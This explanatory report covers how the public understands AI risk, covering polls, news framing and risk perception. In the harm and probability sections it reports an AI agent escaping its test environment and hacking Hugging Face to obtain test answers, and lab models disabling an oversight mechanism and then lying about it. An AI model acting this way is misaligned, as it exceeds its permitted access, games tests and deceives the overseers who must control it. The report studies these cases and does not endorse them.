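# How the Public Comes to Understand AI Risk: Sources of Information and Ways to Judge Complex Risks

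## AI risk and what it means for the public to understand it

Public understanding of AI risk covers what people outside the field know and believe about the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) could do, and how well they can judge claims about it. The harms include false identifications, which have already put people in jail, and much larger dangers. *Catastrophic risk* is the possibility of very many deaths or lasting damage to society, and *existential risk* is the possibility of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Few people can check claims about these larger dangers themselves, so most depend on news, chatbots, experts and institutions, whose accounts often conflict.

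### AI systems and agents

Most of the public argument concerns *general-purpose AI*, software that can perform many different tasks, such as holding a conversation, writing computer code or making pictures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections inside the model whenever it makes a mistake. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. Because the model's abilities come from this process rather than from rules written by engineers, its developers cannot fully predict what it will do, and often cannot trace why a particular question led to a particular answer. The model can also give confident answers that are wrong. The Independent International Scientific Panel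 on AI (2026), a United Nations body, points out that these models produce fluent text more easily than factual text, while users tend to take fluency as a sign of reliability.

An *AI agent* is a model with tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. Additional software lets it plan a step, carry it out, check the result and continue towards a goal that someone has set in ordinary language. A chatbot can write a holiday itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings. Agents have improved so quickly that descriptions of them become outdated within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts thought AI could not carry out projects of several days independently. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete had been doubling every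 four to seven months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Four kinds of harm

"AI risk" is a loose label, and two people who use it may have quite different things in mind.

*Present harms* are already happening to identifiable people. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match. Her complaint alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as probable cause without corroborating evidence. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Facial recognition is a narrow tool, so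 harm from AI does not require an advanced system, although these arrests also depended on police officers acting on a bad match.

*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause using AI. Biological weapons are the example that most worries governments and developers. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop such a weapon. It is hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still hinder that novice.

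*Loss of control* is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. In a small and temporary case in July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing an AI agent's hacking ability when the agent escaped its test environment. It broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to obtain the answers to the test. The damage disclosed at the time was limited. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the incident showed no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Some researchers fear far larger cases, in which regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible and the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. Other experts find such scenarios implausible.

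*Slow social damage* builds up over time rather than in a single event. AI makes persuasive and misleading material cheap to produce and easy to aim at particular people. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns of a gradual erosion of the shared reality on which public trust and democratic debate depend. A voter who has seen enough fabricated recordings may stop believing genuine ones, even though no single recording does much harm. The idea that many such small effects could add up to a wider breakdown is speculative on present evidence.

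These kinds of risk overlap. Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, for example, so misuse is both a present harm and a future danger. The kinds are still worth distinguishing because the evidence for each is so different. A court file can establish a wrongful arrest, but there is no comparable evidence for a loss of control that has not happened.

### Probability and severity

Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) takes a definition of this kind from the US standards body NIST. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. Suppose one danger has a one-in-ten chance of killing 100 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million. Multiplication gives ten expected deaths in both cases:

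0.1 × 100 = 10, and 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 10.

Many people would still worry more about the second danger, because a society might never recover from it. Others would spend the money on preventing the first, which is much more likely to happen. The arithmetic doesn't resolve that disagreement, but it shows that two common habits are mistakes, namely dismissing a danger just because it is unlikely and assuming a danger is likely because it would be terrible.

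Some risks can be estimated by counting. If a country of 50 million people has about 2,500 road deaths a year, a resident's average annual risk of dying on the road is about one in 20,000. The next year's count will show whether the estimate still holds, and insurers can break the risk down by age, vehicle or road.

Nobody can estimate the risk of losing control over advanced AI by counting past cases. An expert who puts the chance at 5% is stating a degree of belief based on arguments and indirect evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that such an event would require systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency in those systems to do so, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Laboratory tests provide evidence about some of these conditions. In one, models that researchers had instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made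 false statements about having done so. The result shows that this behaviour can occur, but it doesn't provide a yearly rate, and experts who accept it can still differ widely about what it implies. Waiting for better numbers is also risky, because the clearest evidence would come only after a catastrophe had happened.

### Four meanings of public understanding

When a risk is this uncertain, it is not obvious what a member of the public would have to do to understand it. "Public understanding" can mean at least four things.

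The most familiar kind of understanding is knowing facts, such as what an agent is or what happened at Hugging Face. Another is having accurate beliefs about likelihood. For events that recur, one can test these beliefs by their *calibration*, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 20% likely, about one in five happens. A third kind is being able to weigh sources and tell a company's test of its own product from an outside evaluation. The last is being able to take part in decisions, which means knowing who is deciding what, having some way to be heard and being able to use it.

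A software engineer who works with coding agents every day might beat nearly everyone she knows on a quiz about AI. She can explain how developers train a model, and she followed the July incident closely. But she also believes that an AI catastrophe within two years is all but certain, an estimate she heard on a podcast and has never compared with any other. She gives a developer's press release the same weight as an independent test, and she doesn't know that her state legislature is holding hearings on an AI bill.

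Information can also change people's estimates of AI risk, but since nobody knows the true probability, it is unclear whether the new estimates are more accurate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, which included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who had known less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more, and those who raised their estimates more also tended to gain more confidence in them. The audience had chosen to attend, so neither figure represents the general public.

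Taking part in decisions also depends on whether people believe they can do anything about a danger. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions put to chatbots, reviews research on risk communication that separates this belief from how threatening the danger seems. A warning can make a danger seem more threatening without changing whether people believe they can act on it.

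### The deficit model and the dialogue model

For a long time, scientists and officials assumed that people opposed a technology, or disagreed with experts about it, because they knew too little, and that more information would change their minds. Scholars call this the *deficit model*, a term the sociologist Brian Wynne coined in the late 1980s as a criticism. An influential 1983 definition of scientific literacy required an understanding of basic facts, the scientific process and policy issues. Most American adults fell short of it, and calls for more science education followed. In a 1985 report, Britain's Royal Society told scientists that informing the public was part of their professional responsibility, though Nerlich (2017), rereading the report, doubts that it fits the deficit model.

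The model predicts that more science education will lead to wider public support for science, and this prediction has done badly. Boston Review's *The Inflated Promise of Science Education* argues that two decades of evidence show no reliable link between the two. One explanation is that people can agree on the facts and still want different things, or can have good reasons to distrust the institution that supplies the facts.

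Critics also objected that the model treats knowledge as something only experts have. People who live with a technology often know things about it that its designers do not. A woman jailed on a false facial recognition match, for example, has learned how police use the software in practice, which nobody could learn from its accuracy score. Other members of the public also know something about AI's risks. Participants in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* raised a wide range of societal risks once they considered particular everyday uses of AI, although earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a narrow set.

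Another problem with the deficit model, especially for AI, is that it depends on a body of knowledge that experts agree on and the public lacks. Science that reaches the headlines is often unfinished. Experts also disagree about the risk of losing control of AI, so a person who rejects one expert's estimate may be agreeing with another's.

Scholars proposed the *dialogue model* as an alternative to the deficit model. Experts still contribute their findings, but citizens contribute their own experience, values and questions, and the exchange can change what experts study or what a government decides. A House of Lords committee in Britain endorsed this approach in 2000, but practice has changed less than the language used to describe it. Trench, in *Towards an Analytical Framework of Science Communication Models*, questions whether any large-scale shift to dialogue took place and argues that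 the two models can coexist if communicators make their choice explicit. Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016), in *The lure of rationality*, explain why the deficit model persists despite the research against it. The fusion energy professionals interviewed for *Professional Perspectives on Community and Public Engagement with Fusion Energy* (2026) still thought largely in terms of what the public did not know.

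That study calls their focus "not wrong", but not necessarily the most effective way to build trust, which seems a fair verdict on the deficit model generally. Some gaps in knowledge do affect judgement. Someone who has never heard of AI agents cannot judge whether companies should test them on computers without an internet connection. Facts about AI also go out of date quickly, so someone who was well informed in 2025 may not be now. *Beyond the deficit model* defends sharing knowledge in a non-paternalistic way against others in the field who treat any one-way communication as contempt for the audience.

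Gitte Meyer usefully distinguishes technical-scientific questions from practical-political ones. Whether an AI agent can break into a well-defended network is a technical question, so a security researcher's answer should count for more than a layperson's. How much danger a country should accept in return for faster medical research is a political question, and the researcher's view on it should count no more than any other citizen's.

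### Three meanings of "unbiased"

People who want to learn about AI risk often ask for an unbiased source, which can mean three things. The source may be *accurate about facts*. It may be *fair between disputed claims*, giving each side's best case and reporting how strong the evidence is. A fair source need not give every claim equal space, since some have been refuted. Or the source may be *neutral between values*, leaving readers to decide what they care about most. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI touches on more than one of these meanings when it describes its own work. It defines "balanced" as evaluating data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism, and calls its role "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

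The Hugging Face break-in shows that an account can be accurate without being neutral. One headline might read that an AI agent escaped and hacked a company, and another that a company loosened its agent's safeguards for a test and failed to contain it. Both are accurate, but they suggest different culprits. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that talk of "rogue" agents draws investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from managers' decisions, which helps to build the company's defence. Their article openly takes a side on who should answer for the breach, so it isn't neutral even if all its facts are right.

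Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quoted opposing views on whether the agent had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said it had not, because it had cheated at a task that people gave it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, rather than malicious goals. Readers learn that the two experts agree on most of what happened and differ mainly over what to call it.

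A source can also be fair and neutral but get its facts wrong. An article published in December 2026 might quote optimists and pessimists with equal care and recommend nothing. If it relied on an outdated assessment from February, it would still mislead readers about what AI agents can do, which is the point in dispute.

Neutrality between values is probably the hardest of the three to achieve, because choosing what to cover is already a judgement about what matters. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier of AI capability and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the previous edition had covered. They give the sensible reason that other assessments deal with those subjects. Still, a reader mainly concerned about wrongful arrest will find less in the report than one who fears loss of control.

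## What people say about AI risk and what surveys can measure

Surveys are the main evidence about what the public believes, and pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in 2026. More Americans are worried about AI than enthusiastic about it, whichever pollster asks. Figures on AI and human survival vary much more, from about a quarter of the public to nearly three quarters, partly because the questions differ so much.

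### Concern and enthusiasm

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the "more excited" share fell from 18% to 9%. Nearly all the growth in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when it rose from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, although AI systems have changed a great deal.

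*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, compares Pew's result with surveys from Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. The five surveys took place between March and October 2026, with samples of 1,320 to 3,488 adults. Each found more negative views than positive ones. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". All five covered only the United States, so they don't measure world opinion.

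The size of the gap depends heavily on which answers a poll offers. Pew's question has a middle option, which 37% chose in June, while only 9% chose the positive answer. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle option. In that poll, 55% expected more harm and 34% more good. The negative shares in the two polls are almost the same, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. A journalist could accurately report that one American in eleven is positive about AI, or that one in three is. Some of the difference may come from what the polls asked about, since a person can feel nervous about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. To isolate the effect of the middle option, a pollster would have to ask the same question with and without it, giving each version to a random half of the same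 sample.

A single survey question about "AI" combines very different expectations about its effects in different areas. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 57% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive effect and 69% a negative one.

### Concern about human survival

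In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to their results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

The 73% figure measures concern, which depends on both how likely a danger seems and how terrible it would be, so it doesn't show how many people expect AI to cause human extinction. A woman who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will wipe out humanity in her daughter's lifetime may well be very concerned, because everyone she loves would die. Her neighbour, who considers extinction probable, could give the same answer. The words "could" and "potentially" in the question also make it easy to agree, and an event can threaten human survival without ending it.

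Other pollsters have worded their questions differently. The polling company YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about AI causing "the end of the human race", and in March 2026 it asked a similar question about "a technology" of any kind. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a poll for the news organisation Politico in which the London firm Public First asked how great the risk was. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

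| Subject of the question | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | YouGov, November 2023 | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Concern that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, March 2026 | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
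| Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Politico poll in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
| Likelihood that humanity will go extinct because of AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27% likely |
| Most important issues | Jain, May–June 2026 | 6% put AI in their top two |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 86% in support |

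These polls also differ in date and method, so wording cannot explain the whole spread. Still, far more people express concern than call extinction likely, which is what one would expect if many worried people regard extinction as improbable.

News headlines often lose such distinctions. The Politico poll's 63% includes 26% who chose "moderate", and respondents were rating the level of risk, not describing their feelings. Landymore (2026) nonetheless reported the result under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Jain's own headline says voters think AI "could" end humanity, although the poll asked whether this was likely. It also equates leaving AI out of one's top two issues with not caring, but a voter who fears extinction in thirty years may still consider this month's rent more urgent. However, the fear rarely becomes a political priority, since only about 2%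 of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two.

The wording of a question about concern can also lead people towards an answer. A commenter on the online forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* thought that YouGov's opening, "How concerned, if at all", was likely to bias the results, and that such flaws were common even among reputable pollsters. One plausible reason for the bias is that some respondents have never thought about the danger before they are asked to choose from several degrees of worry.

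### Support for rules and trust in companies

People can support the same rule because they worry about different risks. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Some may have been thinking of extinction, and others of wrongful arrests or unsafe products for children. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This suggests that more Americans are worried about misuse than about loss of control.

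Opinions about the speed of AI development can depend heavily on whether a poll offers slowing down as an option. In the Politico poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% wanted to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over continuing would probably settle for a slower pace. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. That question measures discontent with the pace but not support for any particular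 response.

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people in charge of AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust in them and 29% had "not so much", while 3% had a lot. Yet about half the respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. These results are compatible, because people can believe an executive is sincere without trusting that person to manage the danger. Many people don't trust politicians to manage it either. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. Still, 68% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the summer that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

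### Differences between the parties

Republicans used to worry more about AI than Democrats. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, they were about 15 points more likely to feel more concerned than excited, but the two parties were level in 2025 (Tech Brew, 2025). By June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans felt more concerned than excited.

Liberals are now more likely than conservatives to worry that AI will end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The gap opened almost entirely because more liberals became worried. The percentages alone don't show whether news, campaigns or something else changed their minds.

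The size of the partisan gap on AI depends on the question. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, a difference small enough to be chance. In the same survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Differing views of government may not fully explain this pattern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", an answer that doesn't mention government. And Labow reports that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

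### How precise a poll can be

A pollster who interviews a random sample will usually miss the true figure by a little. The *margin of error* describes how large that miss is likely to be. For its spring survey, which it also published under the title *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,330 adults. If they had been a simple random sample, the margin for a result near 50%, at the usual 95% confidence level, would be:

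1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,330) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

Real samples are less tidy. If too few young men respond, for instance, the pollster gives extra weight to those who do, and the result then leans on fewer people. The *design effect* measures the precision lost through such adjustments. The centre's was 1.68, so its 1,330 interviews were worth about 790 from a simple random sample. The margin grows by the square root of the design effect:

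2.7 × √1.68 ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

If the centre repeated the survey many times and calculated a range like this each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. Smaller groups have much wider margins. With the same design effect, the margin for the 115 independents in the sample would be about 12 points. These margins don't account for errors caused by the question itself.

### The polls of March and September 2026

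Prominent people in the AI industry publicly warned about the dangers of their own technology between Quinnipiac's March and September polls, but respondents' expectations about AI's effect on daily life hardly changed. In March, 55% expected more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%.

Comparing two polls is less precise than reading one, because both contain error. If each has a margin of 3.5 points, the margin on the difference is about 5 points:

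√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9.

A fall of two points could therefore reflect no change or a small rise, but a very large swing is unlikely. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported an earlier large swing, an 11-point rise from April 2025 to 55% in March.

But the result cannot show that the warnings had no effect. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, which probably made people think of things like work. In March, 70% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) said AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs. Someone could become convinced in September that AI threatens humanity and still expect it to be useful at the office. Some people may also have grown more worried while others grew less so, leaving the total where it was. There was no comparison group of Americans who had missed the warnings, so nobody knows what the September figure would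 have been without them.

Opinion on AI can change within a few months, and a good survey can detect the change. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in the spring and again in the summer. Across the two full samples, opposition to new data centres in respondents' area rose from 49% to 61%, well beyond the margin of error. The share expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 39% over the same months, a difference that could easily be chance. People apparently became more opposed to local data centres without changing their general outlook on AI.

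### Who answers the questions

A poll's margin of error is calculated as if participants were selected at random, as they are in a *probability sample*. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers, while Pew and others recruit a standing panel, mostly by writing to random addresses, and then survey its members online. People in an *opt-in sample* sign themselves up, perhaps for a small payment, and may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting can't correct.

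Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison for this reason. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the question to its probability panel, 3% did. A larger sample would not have fixed the opt-in poll, because it would have reduced chance error but not bias.

The Harvard book-talk audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was even more selective. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, but also to changes in the question, the use of answer ranges and more than two years of AI progress.

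Readers can't always tell which kind of sample a poll used. The Express Tribune's report on the Politico poll says that Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, but not how the firm found them. Pew's panel also answers online, so the word "online" doesn't identify the kind of sample. The stated margin of 2.2 points isn't reassuring either, because it equals the simple formula's result for 2,064 people, with no allowance for a design effect. A poll's margin can be smaller simply because the pollster left something out. The AP-NORC poll had slightly more respondents, 2,140 from a probability panel, but a larger stated margin of 2.9 points.

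YouGov's respondents are also volunteers who joined its panel, so the figure of 61% of liberals who worry about AI ending humanity is less certain than it looks. The rise from 42% is probably more reliable than either figure, provided YouGov recruited and weighted its panel in much the same way both times.

### Percentages and odds

Because "concerned" can mean many things, a survey can ask people for a number instead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict uncertain events, did this with 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. Its research director, Ezra Karger, describes the test in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute first asked for percentages. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from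 any cause.

The institute then surveyed the same people again. This time it gave them a list of events with known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

The first answer, 2%, equals 1 in 50, so the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A government that took these estimates literally would treat AI as one of the gravest dangers it faced if it used the first, but might do nothing if it used the second.

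A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the project, called this "incredibly strong evidence of anchoring bias". *Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen or have in mind. The very unlikely events on the list may have pulled answers down. Asking for a percentage may also pull answers up, because people tend to think in whole numbers and the smallest one above zero is 1%.

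The test changed both the format and the list of examples, so it cannot show how much each contributed. When the institute looked further into the examples by removing the least likely ones from the list, several participants chose the lowest number still on it. Karger isn't sure whether these participants had no idea of the size of the risk or were using the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely".

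Neither answer should count as the public's real estimate. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that when risks are given as odds, some readers take 1 in 700 to be a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Percentages can mislead just as badly. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan wanted to be optimistic and, in Karger's paraphrase, answered "maybe like 15%", a chance many people would find terrifying.

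### Whether the answers are settled beliefs

A person with a settled belief should give roughly the same answer when a pollster changes the format or calls back a few months later. General wariness about AI does fairly well by this standard. It appears in all five surveys that Roser compared, even though their questions differed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also correlated people's spring answers with their summer ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. Opinions about AI's effect were therefore about as stable as people's reports of their own AI use, which most of them presumably know.

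Numerical estimates of extinction risk are much less reliable. An estimate that shrinks 600,000-fold when the question changes can hardly reflect a number respondents already had in mind. Many had probably never put a figure on the chance of human extinction before, and made one up when asked. They may sincerely think something like "it could happen, and I hope somebody is working on it", but that view doesn't correspond to any particular percentage.

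Pollsters could do more to find out what such people think. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting a risk in several formats together. A survey could likewise ask for estimates as both a percentage and odds, point out any contradiction and let respondents revise their answers. Someone who had written both 2% and 1 in 30 million would then have to decide which was closer to what they meant, or say that they didn't know.

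## How news, insiders and campaigns shape views of AI risk

Most people have never watched an AI agent break into a computer system, so most of what they believe about such events comes from other people's accounts. Journalists decide which events to report and what to stress. Other outlets, politicians and friends then repeat the story, often in shorter and stronger words. People judge it partly by how it makes them feel and who is telling it.

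### What makes the news

Editors have a good deal of influence over which subjects readers think about, even though they can't make readers agree with them. Researchers call this *agenda-setting*. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested the idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and measured how much attention nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters gave each issue. The correlation between the voters' priorities and the coverage was 0.97, almost a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw cautioned that this didn't prove agenda-setting. Editors may have been following their readers' interests, and both groups had their own good reasons to care about the Vietnam War.

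*Framing* means presenting an issue in a way that emphasizes some aspects over others. OpenAI changed its framing of the Hugging Face break-in within weeks. The company writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later attributed the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The first description would lead most readers to ask about firewalls and passwords, and the second to ask whether developers can control what their models try to do.

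### Which risks the news covered

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, measured which AI risks reach the news. They collected 31,252 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. An AI model, GPT-4o, picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the harmful effects, producing a list of 36,793 harms from 12,385 articles. It then sorted each harm into one of seven categories from a catalogue that combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The researchers sorted 300 of the harms by hand, and the model scored 0.90 against their labels on a scale where 1 is perfect.

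Social, economic and environmental harms were the category mentioned most often in the United States (37% of articles) and South Africa (45%). Misuse came first in the other four countries. Safety failures appeared in 20% of American articles, but that category ranges from a chatbot's mistakes to the loss of control over civilisation. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of 27 countries by the same researchers, counted existential risk separately and found that it ranked fifth of six categories.

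Within the United States, coverage differed with the political leaning of the outlet. An article could count in more than one category.

| Type of harm | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Left- and right-leaning outlets that worried about the same kind of harm often focused on different culprits and victims. Right-leaning outlets wrote about governments making AI "woke" and chatbots that favour liberal newspapers. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminates against applicants of colour and AI that spreads extremist content. In covering safety failures, left-leaning outlets described guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass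 harm and extinction.

These differences don't follow a steady trend from left to right, since centre-right outlets mentioned social, economic and environmental harms more than any other group, in 40% of their articles. The right-leaning figures come from only about 460 articles, so one or two outlets that published heavily could have influenced them strongly.

The sample also contains only articles in English, and the researchers could retrieve just 17.5% of those they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Every article counts equally, regardless of how many people read it. The most serious limitation now is that the data end in October 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers the same period, so neither analysis includes the summer of 2026, when AI agents hacking real companies became front-page news.

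### Vivid examples

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) called this shortcut the *availability heuristic*. It works fairly well, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. But events that were recent, dramatic or heavily reported are also easier to remember.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which people estimated how many Americans died each year from various causes. Participants thought that homicide killed about as many people as strokes, which actually killed 11 times as many. Two newspapers showed a similar bias, running about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Each homicide therefore received roughly 300 times as much coverage as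 each death from disease. Slovic and colleagues were cautious about causation, since newspapers may follow their readers' concerns as well as shape them.

A film about murderous robots can make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine without making it any more likely. Judging risks by how easily they come to mind can also lead people to overlook a danger. Slovic and colleagues cite research on people living on flood plains, who struggled to imagine a flood worse than any they had experienced. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so someone who relies on memory may conclude too quickly that there won't be one.

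Scientists who warn the public about a risk can lose control of how others use the warning. In the 1970s, researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, warned the public of a remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. People first praised them for acting responsibly. But the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and critics eventually vilified the scientists who had spoken up. AI researchers who talk about extinction face a similar problem, though the comparison doesn't show whether their fears are justified.

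### Dread and unfamiliarity

How frightening a danger seems depends on its qualities as well as the number of deaths it causes. In 1987, Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people had rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary. Two factors explained much of the pattern in the ratings. *Dread* is high when a danger seems uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and threatens people who never agreed to it. *Unfamiliarity* is high when a danger is new, hard to observe and poorly understood, or when its effects are delayed. Nuclear power scored high on both. People thought hazards that evoked more dread were riskier, and they wanted governments to regulate them more strictly. Experts' ratings of risk followed expected deaths more closely.

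People could rate AI very differently on these scales depending on which AI they have in mind. A chatbot that helps with homework is familiar, and using it is voluntary. A future system that escapes human control would be new, hard to understand and dangerous even to people who never chose to use it. Someone can therefore use AI every day and still dread future systems.

Liking a technology can also make it seem safer. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies this line of research to AI, notes that people often judge useful technologies to be less risky. But usefulness is a poor guide to the risk of losing control of an AI, since a model's skill at writing emails is no evidence that its developers could stop it.

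### How people amplify a risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues wanted to explain why events that do little physical harm can have enormous consequences. One of their examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, led to stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power.

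In their framework, news of a danger passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, officials, activists and friends. Each strengthens some parts of the message and drops others. People tend to see a risk as greater when they hear a lot about it, experts argue over it, the story is dramatic and the words evoke powerful images. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and their changes made the risk seem greater.

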